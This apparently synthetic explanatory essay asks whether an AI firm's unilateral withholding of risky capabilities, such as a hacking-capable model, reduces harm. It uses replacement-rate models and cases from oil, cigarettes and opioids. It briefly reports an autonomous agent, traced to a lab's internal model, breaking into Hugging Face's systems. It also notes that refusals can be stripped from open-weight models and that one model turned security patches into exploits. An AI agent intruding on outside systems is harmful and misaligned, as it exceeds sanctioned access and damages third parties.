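# When One AI Firm's Unilateral Restraint Reduces Harm

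## What is unilateral restraint, and what would it mean for it to work?

Unilateral restraint is a firm's decision to withhold, limit or delay a risky capability without an agreement that its rivals will do the same. In AI, the capability is usually something a model can do for its users, such as finding security flaws in software or giving advice on dangerous biology. The firm gives up some sales in the hope of reducing harm, but whether harm falls depends a good deal on what everyone else does.

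By the spring of 2026, Anthropic, an American AI developer, had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In April, through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it kept the model off general sale and gave it to roughly 50 organisations that maintain important software. Eight weeks later, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. If that forecast was right, attackers had to wait a year at most. That might be long enough to repair a lot of software, or it might only delay attackers slightly before they got the same help from another supplier.

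### Five ways of holding back

People use "withholding" for at least five different acts, and each leaves different risks in place.

The most drastic form of unilateral restraint is not developing a capability at all. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes measures that affect which capabilities companies build from measures that affect who gets them afterwards. A capability that a firm never trained cannot leak from it or cause an accident in its laboratory.

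Non-deployment means not offering a capability to outside users, whether or not the firm goes on developing it or using it internally. This is a weaker step than it sounds, because a model used only internally can still cause harm outside the firm. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's investigation traced the intrusion mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. An undeployed model can also speed up its owner's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, in which the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI, though Anthropic suspects the true figure is somewhat lower. So a firm can decline to deploy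 a model and still be racing. By November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) had reported a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing the strongest models and, separately, whether to train new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Restricted release means offering a capability only to selected users, such as organisations that defend software. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes three degrees of it for AI with hacking skills. For low-risk capabilities, the developer promotes wide access. For riskier ones, it checks who its customers are and gives some defenders priority. For the riskiest, it denies access by default and admits only a few vetted defenders or, in the extreme case, only itself and governments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one way to implement restricted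 release. When a user asks for help that could serve attack as well as defence, the system checks whether the user has passed a review. Users who have passed get a version of the model with the capability, and everyone else gets a version without it.

Delayed release postpones when a capability becomes widely available, and it helps only if somebody uses the time. Commey models a policy that gives selected defenders a model before the public. The policy succeeds only if the defenders finish putting protection in place before the public release and before attackers find an equivalent elsewhere. Suppose defenders need two years on average, and attackers need three months. A one-year delay then succeeds about 11 percent of the time. An endless delay would barely improve on that, succeeding one time in nine, because the attackers are eight times as fast.

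A firm can also restrict a model it has already released. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) lists the tools: cutting off particular users, capping how often they can call the model, blocking a capability or a type of use, and shutting the model down. These tools work only if the model runs behind the developer's own interface. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Even a hosted model is hard to cut back once customers depend on it.

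One firm's policy can combine several of these acts. Anthropic began with a restricted release. In June it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic delayed the general release and limited the product, but it did not stop developing such models.

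These acts are unilateral because none of them needs a rival's consent. The distinction also matters in law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a lab pausing alone raises little antitrust concern because it has made no agreement with anyone, whereas an American court might treat a formal pact among labs to stop releasing products as an illegal restriction of output.

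A firm can also make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to hold back that applies only if rivals act in a stated way or the firm has a stated lead. Anthropic has written that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework allows it to loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI stays more protective than that developer. A common rule, by contrast, is a limit, such as a statute, that binds every competing firm at once.

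### What counts as working

A firm that stops selling a hacking tool can truthfully say that attackers no longer use its tool, but victims care about the total harm from attacks. The net effect of restraint is the change in total harm, after rivals and users have responded, compared with what would have happened without the restraint. Restraint works if it lowers total harm.

Suppose a firm withholds a model that would have helped with 100 attacks in a year, and 70 of those attacks go ahead with a competitor's equally good product. The replacement rate, the share of harmful use blocked on a firm's own product that moves to other suppliers, is 70 percent, and the firm has prevented 30 attacks. Suppose also that defenders would have used the same model to stop 40 other attacks, and have no substitute. Restraint then leads to ten more attacks overall, even though the firm's own product no longer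 contributes to any.

Marginal risk is the risk a product adds beyond what is already available from other sources. OpenAI's framework calls for staff to estimate it before a deployment by reviewing which other companies' models have crossed the same danger thresholds and what safeguards those companies apply. If an equally capable model is already on the market with no safeguards, adding or removing one supplier changes the risk little.

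The rival product is usually not available yet, and the size of the benefit then depends on lead time, which is how long it takes until another supplier offers an equivalent capability to the users in question. Lead time can differ greatly between users even when a rival model has a single release date. Commey separates three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency or a well-funded criminal group, may steal a model's parameters, buy access through intermediaries or turn to a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders with small budgets often have none of the sophisticated attackers' options and would not use the illegal ones.

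In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of having a substitute by year t is 1 − e^(−λt). At rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, a sophisticated attacker has a 61 percent chance of having found a substitute and a defender has a 50 percent chance, so withholding delays the defender more. Withholding works best against opportunistic attackers with a rate near zero, because it denies them almost the whole capability. Commey chose these rates to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. Whatever the rates, the claim that withholding "buys us a year" is incomplete unless it specifies whose access is delayed.

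### The direct and the indirect route

Restraint can work directly, through the firm's own product, by reducing harmful use now. The size of this effect depends on the replacement rate, the lead time and the harm to defenders.

Restraint can also work indirectly, by changing what other people do. Rivals may hold back too, customers may start to ask for safer products, or a government may pass a law. These changes can reduce harm even when the restraint has no direct effect, because it may persuade a lawmaker without hindering any attackers. Restraint can also increase harm if a competitor sees the withheld product as a gap in the market and hurries to fill it. Evidence that attackers found a substitute, or that they had to wait, therefore doesn't settle whether the restraint worked.

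People in the industry are mostly pessimistic about acting alone. Anthropic argues that one lab's pause in development "would change who the front-runner is" and do little to start a wider deliberation. In July 2026, staff from several leading labs signed a statement saying that competitive pressure prevents any lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took its headline from the standard model of such situations, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by carrying on.

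*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, imagines the opposite case, a three-month halt that outsiders can verify, with the staff moved to safety research. The post argues that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under pressure to follow, since both their leaders have said things like "if the others stop, we would stop too", and that politicians would take the danger more seriously. A commenter replied that a firm can do this only once and that the chance of a global pause following is very low. They disagree about how observers would react, which can't be settled by counting attackers or substitutes.

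Three terms from economics help in judging such arguments. The first is signalling, which means showing a hidden quality by doing something that would be too expensive for a firm without it. For example, a used-car seller might offer to pay for any repairs in the first two years. The offer is evidence that the car is sound, because a seller who knew the gearbox was failing could not afford to make it. Commey notes, however, that controlled access protects an AI lab's subscription revenue and its hold on users whether or not it improves anyone's security. When restraint is profitable anyway, onlookers can learn little from it about how much the firm cares.

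Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint, or from a programme's good name, without doing one's share. If one tenant in a shared flat cleans the kitchen every Sunday, the others get a clean kitchen without doing any of the work. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) finds that an industry's reputation creates the same problem. When outsiders cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, an accident at one plant damages every firm's reputation, and one firm's good conduct improves its competitors' reputations. Similarly, if an AI lab's caution persuaded legislators that the industry could police itself, its least cautious rivals would benefit too.

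Adverse selection here means a programme's tendency to attract the firms with the most to hide, because joining requires little and outsiders cannot tell members apart. Suppose a website sells a "trusted trader" badge to any builder for ten pounds and checks nothing. The builders with the worst records have the most reason to buy one. In its 2001 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences honoured George Akerlof for the general theory of adverse selection and Michael Spence for the theory of signalling.

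### What pollution programmes can tell us about AI

AI labs have been holding models back for only a few years, so there are few cases to study. Environmental policy has a much longer record of firms binding themselves, including through voluntary programmes, which are sets of commitments beyond legal requirements that firms may choose to join. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, put the number run by American federal and state governments at up to 200, with more than 300 in the European Union. Industry and private bodies run others, including the chemical industry's Responsible Care and the environmental management standard ISO 14001. ISO 14001 offers third-party certification, in which an outside auditor confirms that a firm meets the standard.

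These programmes are very useful to researchers because some pollution reporting is compulsory. American factories above a certain size must report their toxic releases to the government whether or not they have joined a programme, so researchers can compare joiners with non-joiners without relying on what the joiners choose to disclose.

Comparing facilities that made a commitment with those that did not can cast doubt on an apparent success. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to join its 33/50 Program, which aimed to halve releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 1995. The agency declared the goal met a year early. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined, some of which had made their own commitment and some of which had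 not. Releases fell over the period, but making a commitment was not associated with the fall. Other findings are mixed. Coglianese and Nash cite one estimate that participation cut releases by about 28 percent in the first three years, and another study in which the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared once the researcher excluded two ozone-depleting substances that firms had to phase out anyway. These researchers had data on releases, but there is no public register of AI misuse that would let anyone run the same test on a lab.

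The comparison with AI breaks down because the harm one AI firm refuses to enable can more easily move to another firm. A tonne of solvent that one factory keeps out of a river is a tonne less in the river, whatever the factory upstream does. The factory can usually fit a filter and go on selling the same paint, so its customers have no reason to leave. If the filter raises the price, some may leave, and part of the pollution moves with them. With a dangerous AI capability, the harmful use is what the customer came for, so a refusal gives that customer a reason to look elsewhere. Coglianese and Nash calculate a programme's effect from the number of participants and the average effect of each. That makes sense for tonnes of pollution, but if five firms sell the same hacking capability and four of them stop, a determined attacker can still get it from the fifth.

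Programme studies also measure the effect of joining a group, which an AI lab that holds back on its own has not done. Lenox calls firms that improve their conduct but stay outside the industry's programme "loners". They may be highly visible companies, or foreign ones under closer scrutiny, with private reasons to behave well whatever others do. They are the nearest thing in this literature to a lab practising unilateral restraint, but a study that compares members with non-members puts them in the comparison group with the free riders, so it cannot show what the loners achieved. Such a study also usually misses any influence that members have on firms outside the programme. Coglianese and Nash leave that influence aside as weak at best, but influence on other firms is a large part of what the indirect route offers a lab acting alone.

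## How much harm remains once rivals replace what one firm withholds?

The direct effect of restraint depends on how many would-be misusers move to a rival and how much damage they do with its product. A short formula accounts for both. The numbers in the examples are illustrative, except those from named studies.

### The replacement formula

Let r be the replacement rate, and let k be the harm per use at the rival relative to the harm per use at the restrained firm. If misuse of the two products does equal damage, k is 1. For every 100 units of harm that the firm's product would have enabled, restraint removes 100 and the rivals add back 100 × r × k. So the share of harm averted is

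1 − r·k

Suppose the firm's own product would have caused 100 units of harm, and 80 percent of the misuse moves to rivals (r = 0.8). If each misuse does as much harm on a rival's product as on the firm's (k = 1), rivals add back 80 units and restraint averts 20 percent of the harm. If each does 1.5 times as much harm (k = 1.5), perhaps because the rival doesn't monitor its users, rivals add back 120 units. Harm then rises by 20 percent of what the firm's product would have caused, even though a fifth of the misuse has stopped. Restraint breaks even when k equals 1/r, which is 1.25 in this case. Any harm from defenders losing the model must still be subtracted from the harm averted.

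Climate economists use the same formula for oil. When someone shuts an oil field, other producers pump more, and the share of the lost output that they replace is called "leakage". In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) start with the emissions of the barrel that stays in the ground, then subtract the leakage rate times the emissions of a replacement barrel. From well to exhaust pipe, a barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of emissions and an average barrel about 520, so k is 0.8. With leakage of about 57 percent, the replacement oil adds back roughly 300 kilograms, so closing an oil-sands field avoids about 350 kilograms per barrel. If the replacement oil also comes from oil sands, k is 1 and the reduction drops to about 280 kilograms.

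For AI, k depends on both the rival's safeguards and the rival's skill, which can have opposite effects. One example is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and it refused none of them, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but anyone who runs it on their own machines can remove the refusals. On the full exploit benchmark, though, GLM-5.2 reached 21 percent of the goals, against 57 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

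An attacker who had to use GLM-5.2 would get weaker help with fewer restrictions. If the model can do the job, the missing safeguards matter most and k may be above 1. If the job is too hard for it, the attack may fail. A cheaper model also lets an attacker try more often. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

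### What sets the replacement rate

In an ordinary market, r depends on how buyers and rival sellers respond to price. Economists measure the response with an elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by one percent. Call the size of the demand elasticity e_D and the rivals' supply elasticity e_S. When a small supplier withdraws, the price rises until buyers' cutbacks and rivals' extra output together close the gap. Only the buyers' part is a real reduction, and as a share of what the supplier withdrew it comes to

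e_D / (e_D + e_S)

Suppose rivals sell nearly everything in a market of 1,000 units a year, where the elasticity of demand (e_D) is 0.5 and the elasticity of rivals' supply (e_S) is 1.5. If a small firm stops selling its 20 units, the price rises by about one percent. Buyers then take 5 fewer units and rivals supply about 15 more, which together make up the 20 units withdrawn. Total use falls by only 25 percent of what the firm withdrew, so r, the share that rivals replace, is 75 percent.

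Prest and colleagues derive this result by assuming only that higher prices discourage buyers and encourage sellers, without assuming any particular kind of competition. They average 21 published estimates of the demand elasticity for oil and nine of the supply elasticity, getting 0.33 and 0.42, which imply leakage of 56 percent. Because the estimates vary a lot, they also run 1.53 million simulations with different combinations of leakage and emissions, and total emissions fall in nearly 99 percent of them.

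Prest and colleagues were arguing partly against "perfect substitution", the claim that other producers replace every barrel one producer leaves in the ground. People have used this claim to defend oil drilling in the United States. Full replacement can happen only if buyers ignore the price completely, or if rivals can supply any amount at an unchanged price. Prest and colleagues call both conditions implausible for oil.

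The second condition is much more plausible for software. An oil company that wants to sell more has to drill, and the next well often costs more than the last. A company that sells access to an AI model can serve another customer by running another copy, and its only extra cost is computing power. Users can copy an open-weight model themselves without anyone agreeing to supply them, and the thousandth download costs no more than the first. So when one supplier withdraws, the price of the alternatives hardly changes and few users have a reason to give up. In the formula, e_S becomes very large, the net reduction shrinks towards zero and r approaches 1. A shortage of chips could slow the replacement for heavy users, but probably not for an attacker who needs only a few hundred dollars of computing.

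The elasticity formula assumes that the firm is small. For a market with a few large firms, the usual starting point is a model that the French mathematician Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given, and the price depends on the total. If the demand curve is a straight line and all firms have the same constant cost per unit, then when one of n firms leaves, total output falls by 1/n of what that firm sold, and the other firms replace the rest.

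Suppose buyers would take 60 units if the price only covered costs. Each of n firms then sells 60/(n + 1). Two firms sell 20 each, and if one leaves, the other expands to 30 and replaces half of the lost sales. Five firms sell 10 each, and if one leaves, the other four expand to 12 each and replace 80 percent of the lost sales, so the total drops from 50 to 48. Rivals don't replace all the lost sales because selling more would lower the price of every unit they sell.

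The number of firms selling AI has been rising in this range. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the concentration index of the market for running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The index is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a market of n equal firms scores 10,000/n. The fall is like going from about two equal firms to about five. If Cournot's assumptions held, the replacement rate for a typical firm would have risen from just over half to almost 80 percent.

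Those assumptions may be too favourable to restraint. If firms sell identical products and compete by undercutting each other, any two are enough to drive the price down to cost. One of three sellers could then leave without changing total sales, so r would be 1.

For ordinary customers, however, AI models are far from identical. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied what happened when new models arrived on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor dropped, but use of competing models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly attracted heavy use without any visible loss to the rivals he compared it with, so much of that use was probably new. This evidence doesn't directly give the diversion ratio, which measures where demand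 goes when a product changes its price or disappears. But if adding a product creates new use, withdrawing it might remove some, and r could be well below 1.

MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, which discusses this work, adds that older models often keep their users after better ones come out, even though switching models on OpenRouter is very easy. It suggests that trying out a new model may cost more than it seems to, or that customers have built their software around the old one.

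I would be a mistake to carry these results straight over to attackers.

 

Fradkin's data cover mostly programming and role-play, and they show what happens when a model appears, which may differ from what happens when one is withdrawn. He also found that popular apps typically use several models at once. An attacker who already has accounts with three suppliers loses little when one of them cuts off access. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of OpenRouter traffic, finds that overall demand responds only weakly to price, while hobbyists are very sensitive to cost. A weak response to price means a low e_D and a higher r. If attackers divide in a similar way, the casual ones might give up, as Commey assumes, and the determined ones would pay whatever the next supplier charges.

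### When one supplier is enough

Market models add up units of use, which suits harms such as fraud, where doubling use roughly doubles the damage. Other harms depend on whether anyone supplies the capability at all. For instance, a second open-weight release adds little harm beyond the first.

Suppose each of n firms independently releases the capability with probability p. The chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that someone does is

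1 − (1 − p)^n

With five firms and p = 0.2, the chance that at least one releases the capability is 67 percent. If one firm withholds it, the chance is still 59 percent. The eight-point difference is the chance that this firm would have released the capability and none of the other four would.

A firm that has already decided to release has more influence than that. Its release would make the capability certain to be available. If it changes its mind and has four rivals, the chance falls to 59 percent, so its restraint has a 41 percent chance of keeping the capability off the market. With nine rivals, restraint has only a 13 percent chance of doing so.

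| Firms at the start | Share of sales rivals replace when one leaves (Cournot) | Chance that someone releases (p = 0.2) | Chance after one firm drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% | 20% |
| 3 | 67% | 49% | 36% |
| 5 | 80% | 67% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 89% | 87% |

Real firms do not decide independently, because they read the same research, hire each other's staff and answer to the same regulators. If one lab concludes that a release is safe, the others probably lean toward the same conclusion, so a lab about to release is less likely to be the only one. The calculation also keeps p fixed, though rivals may speed up or slow down their development when one lab holds back.

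Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, show that this situation goes wrong even if everyone involved means well. When several agents can each take a step that affects all of them, and each relies on its own judgment of the common good, the step happens more often than it should. Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and five labs each have a 20 percent chance of mistaking it for a good idea. At least one of them will go ahead 67 percent of the time. In effect, the most optimistic lab decides for everybody. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, likens this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much.

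*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) proposes, as a remedy for the curse, that agents should be reluctant to act alone when others in the same position would not act. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the curse does not apply to agents in general, and a commenter there observes that agents who know they are fallible will act conservatively. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history gives the conformity principle little support, as Bostrom and his co-authors concede.

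The curse gives a lab deciding whether to release a reason to distrust its own optimism, especially if equally capable rivals have looked at the same capability and held back. But a lab that corrects its own judgment removes only its own chance of error. In the example, there is still a 59 percent chance that at least one of the other four labs makes a mistaken release.

### What a delay is worth

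Even if rivals eventually replace everything a firm withholds, they may take time to do so, and restraint prevents harm in the meantime. If a withheld product would have caused 100 units of harm a month, and a rival releases an equivalent after four months, restraint prevents 400 units of harm. After that, the rival's product causes the same harm each month, so restraint prevents no more.

So r depends on the period it is measured over. Over the first year, restraint averts 400 units out of 1,200, so the replacement rate is 67 percent. Over three years, it averts 400 out of 3,600, and the rate is 89 percent. Oil follows a similar pattern. Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, used 84 past changes in oil taxes to estimate what would happen if only the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, imposed an extra 20-point charge on oil production.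 Producers elsewhere would offset 16 to 37 percent of the cut in the first five years, and 58 to 82 percent by the end of the century. Most existing wells cannot pump much more at short notice, but a higher price encourages companies to look for new oil. The AI equivalent of exploration is training a new model, which takes months instead of decades.

A delay can have a lasting benefit if defenders use it. Suppose they repair enough software in the four months to make later attacks 30 percent less harmful. When the rival product arrives, it causes 70 units of harm a month instead of 100, so restraint averts a further 30 units each month. Over a year, that adds up to 360 units, almost as much as the delay itself averted.

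Only repairs that would not have happened otherwise belong in this sum. If a wave of attacks would have pushed defenders to make the same repairs a year later, the extra saving stops at 360. Repairs also protect no one until they reach users, and in the meantime they can show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

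### Which of these numbers exist for AI

Lead time is the easiest input to estimate, because testers can give old and new models the same tasks. On hacking tasks, AISI put the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in July 2026, and Epoch AI put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October. But test scores don't measure how soon attackers start using a new model, so the real delay could be longer.

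Researchers can also count suppliers and estimate parts of k by comparing models' skill and refusal rates. Converting those scores into harm per use is much harder. A model that refuses half as many requests won't necessarily do twice the damage, because many of the extra answers may be useless to an attacker or easy to find elsewhere.

Nobody has good figures for r among people who misuse AI. Prest and colleagues point out that even with oil, it isn't feasible to observe which producer pumped more because a particular well closed. Economists work around this by using decades of data on prices and quantities. AI has only a few years of such data, and the data don't separate attackers from other users. A lab usually cannot see where the people it bans go next. Estimates of p, the probability that a rival will release, are also mostly guesswork.

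This uncertainty can determine whether restraint reduces or increases harm. Restraint averts 65 percent of the harm if r is 0.5 and k is 0.7, but increases harm by about 24 percent if r is 0.95 and k is 1.3. An estimate of what restraint achieved is therefore of little use without a range for both r and k. The 400 units from the delay are more certain, since they depend mainly on there being no equivalent product for four months.

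### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) noted that most people don't take this argument very seriously, but that anyone who judges actions by the difference they make will find it very hard to dispute. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, sets out the difficulty for consequentialism, the view that only results matter. If many people together cause a bad outcome, but no single person's act changes it, consequentialism seems unable to condemn any of them.

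A firm's excuse that rivals would cause the harm anyway holds completely only if r·k is at least 1 and rivals can step in at once. With r = 0.8 and k = 1, a firm that releases a risky product adds 20 units of harm for every 100 the product enables. If rivals need four months to catch up, the firm also adds all the harm done in those months. But if r·k is above 1, a careful firm that stays in the market reduces harm by keeping customers away from a worse supplier.

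The excuse also gets weaker as more firms leave. In the five-firm Cournot example, total sales fall from 50 to 48 when the first firm leaves, then to 45, 40, 30 and finally 0. The first firm to leave prevents 2 units of use, and the last prevents 30. Each firm could truthfully say that leaving first would achieve very little, even though use would end if all five left.

Glover described a further possibility he called a spiral. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, explains it with a political party that is losing support. Each lost vote makes the party look more hopeless, which drives away more voters, so a single vote can matter even when the party has no chance of winning. A lab's withdrawal would work the same way if it made the next lab more likely to withdraw. The replacement formula leaves out this effect because it treats rivals' policies as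 fixed.

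## What happened when one company stopped selling a harmful product that rivals still sold?

Researchers cannot yet measure the replacement rate for AI misuse, but they have come much closer for cigarettes and prescription painkillers, because shops record sales of these products and governments count deaths. The evidence on execution drugs and Brazilian soy is less precise, but it covers cases in which almost every major supplier refused.

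### CVS and cigarettes

On September 3, 2014, the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 stores. Supermarkets, petrol stations and other pharmacies went on selling the same brands. Smokers could still buy them by making a short trip, so one would expect rivals to replace nearly all of the lost sales.

Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, tracked household cigarette purchases after CVS stopped selling tobacco. The 8,952 households in the study had bought cigarettes in the summer of 2014 and regularly scanned their shopping for a market research firm. A household counted as having stopped if it bought no cigarettes for six months. Of the 185 households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS, 31 percent stopped within a year, compared with 19 percent of those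 that had bought only at other shops.

Part of that gap exists because CVS-only households already smoked less. They had bought a median of four packs in the three months before the change, compared with ten for households that used other shops. After adjusting for this and for other differences, such as income, Polinski and colleagues estimated that CVS-only households were 38 percent more likely to stop, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 81 percent.

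Light smokers often go months without buying cigarettes, so the researchers also looked at the same months a year earlier. In that earlier period, 17 percent of CVS-only households stopped buying cigarettes, compared with 27 percent after CVS's exit. Among all other households, the figure was 12 percent in both years. The exit therefore seems to have led about one in ten CVS-only households to stop buying, although this estimate rests on only 94 households in the second year.

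The 453 households that had bought cigarettes both at CVS and elsewhere were no more likely to stop buying them than households that had never bought them at CVS. Presumably they just bought more from the other shops they already used. These households matter most for the replacement rate because they had bought almost three-quarters of the cigarettes that CVS sold to the panel. If purchases by households that bought only at CVS fell by a tenth, and other shops replaced the rest of CVS's sales to the panel, the replacement rate was about 97 percent. The true rate may be lower, since some households may have cut down without stopping.

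Polinski and colleagues also compared total cigarette sales in 13 states where CVS had a market share of at least 15 percent with sales in three states that had no CVS stores. Over eight months, smokers in the 13 states bought an estimated 95 million fewer packs than they otherwise would have, a drop of 1 percent. In the household panel, CVS had sold about 3.4 percent of all cigarettes. If its share of cigarette sales was the same in the 13 states, other shops replaced about 70 percent of its sales. Its share was probably higher there, because these were its strongest states, and that would make the replacement rate higher too.

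The fall in the state results, though, is larger than the loss of one shop can easily explain. The results imply that each smoker bought about 5 fewer packs over the eight months. Panel households bought roughly 80 packs in that much time, so this would be a drop of more than 6 percent, almost twice CVS's share of the panel's purchases. Some of the drop may come from the anti-smoking campaign that CVS ran at the same time. AJMC's *CVS Taking Tobacco From Stores Prompted Quit Attempts* quotes the CVS researchers crediting both the end of sales and "a robust smoking cessation program". Or the three comparison states, Colorado, Oregon and Washington, may have differed in some way unrelated to CVS. CVS also paid for the study and employed all its authors. The household results, which were checked against the previous year, are easier to believe.

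CVS gave up revenue when it stopped selling tobacco. INFORMS's *Banning Unhealthy Products in Plea for Public Health Has Financial Downfalls* (2021) describes research by Ali Goli and Pradeep Chintagunta, who found that dropping tobacco may reduce a retailer's gross sales by as much as 4 percent, because smokers who come in for cigarettes also buy other things. As of 2017, none of the other four largest pharmacy chains had followed CVS, according to *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption*.

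### OxyContin and heroin

Cigarettes from other shops are no more dangerous than the ones CVS sold, but when the drug company Purdue Pharma made its painkiller OxyContin harder to abuse, many users switched to more dangerous drugs.

OxyContin releases a large dose of the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who crushed the original pill and snorted or injected it got the whole dose at once. On August 5, 2010, Purdue stopped shipping that pill, and four days later it began shipping a version that turned gummy when crushed. Patients who swallowed the pill whole got the same relief at the same price. The change is therefore closer to an AI firm adding safeguards than to one withdrawing a model. No other company could supply the old pill, so a user who wanted a substitute had to find a different drug.

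The change reduced misuse of Purdue's own product, OxyContin. Self-reported misuse fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. But deaths involving heroin, which had hardly changed over the previous decade, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people in the same four years.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, asked how much of the rise in heroin deaths Purdue had caused. The new pill reached every state at once, so they had no unaffected state for comparison. Instead, they compared states by their earlier rates of OxyContin misuse, reasoning that the change should have the biggest effect where misuse had been most common. Before 2010, heroin death rates in high-misuse and low-misuse states were nearly equal and moved in parallel. The year after the change, they began to rise faster in the high-misuse states. Each percentage-point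 drop in the share of people misusing OxyContin led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000. If the same relationship held nationwide, the new pill could account for as much as 80 percent of the increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues found no effect on total overdose deaths.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) used a statistical test on monthly data to find when heroin deaths began to climb. They identified September 2010, one month after the original OxyContin disappeared. They then sorted states into four groups, according to whether each state was above or below the median on earlier heroin deaths, a proxy for how easy heroin was to get, and on earlier oxycodone consumption, a proxy for how many people might switch. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, but most in the states above the median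 on both measures. Evans and colleagues concluded that a heroin death had replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented.

In the replacement formula, r·k was about 1. The death counts don't show how much of this came from the number of people who switched and how much from heroin being deadlier. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment that gives a rough idea. A third said they had replaced it with other drugs, most often heroin, and only 3 percent said they had stopped abusing drugs altogether. If 40 of every 100 users gave up misusing OxyContin and 33 of those 40 moved to something else, r was about 0.8, and a substitute 1.2 times as deadly would have been enough to cancel the benefit. People in treatment may not be typical, so the split between r and k could be quite different.

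Not everyone accepts that Purdue's change was the main cause. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the findings as mixed and points to research that dates the switch to heroin before 2010. Alpert and colleagues find a slight rise in heroin deaths from 2007 but argue that it can't explain the sharp break in 2010. Their results also hold when Florida, which was closing "pill mills" (clinics that handed out opioids freely) at about the same time, is excluded. Evans and colleagues found no similar downturn that quarter in any of the seven other opioids they checked, which makes a general crackdown an unlikely explanation.

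The two studies provide strong evidence that the new pill pushed people to heroin, but weaker evidence that it had no benefit at all. An estimate of no change in total deaths is consistent with a small decrease or increase, and a few years of death counts would miss most of the people who never became addicted because the pill had lost its appeal.

### Execution drugs

People disagree about whether an execution is a harm, but we can still judge the drug makers by their own aim, which was to stop prisons from using their products to kill people.

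Hospira was the only American maker of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that states used in lethal injections. It stopped production in 2011, and the European Union banned exports of such drugs for executions the same year, according to Live Science's *Death and Medicine*. States searched for supplies wherever they could and traded their remaining stocks with each other, Illinois Public Media reported. Many then switched to pentobarbital, which vets use to put animals down, until its Danish producer also refused to supply it for executions, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

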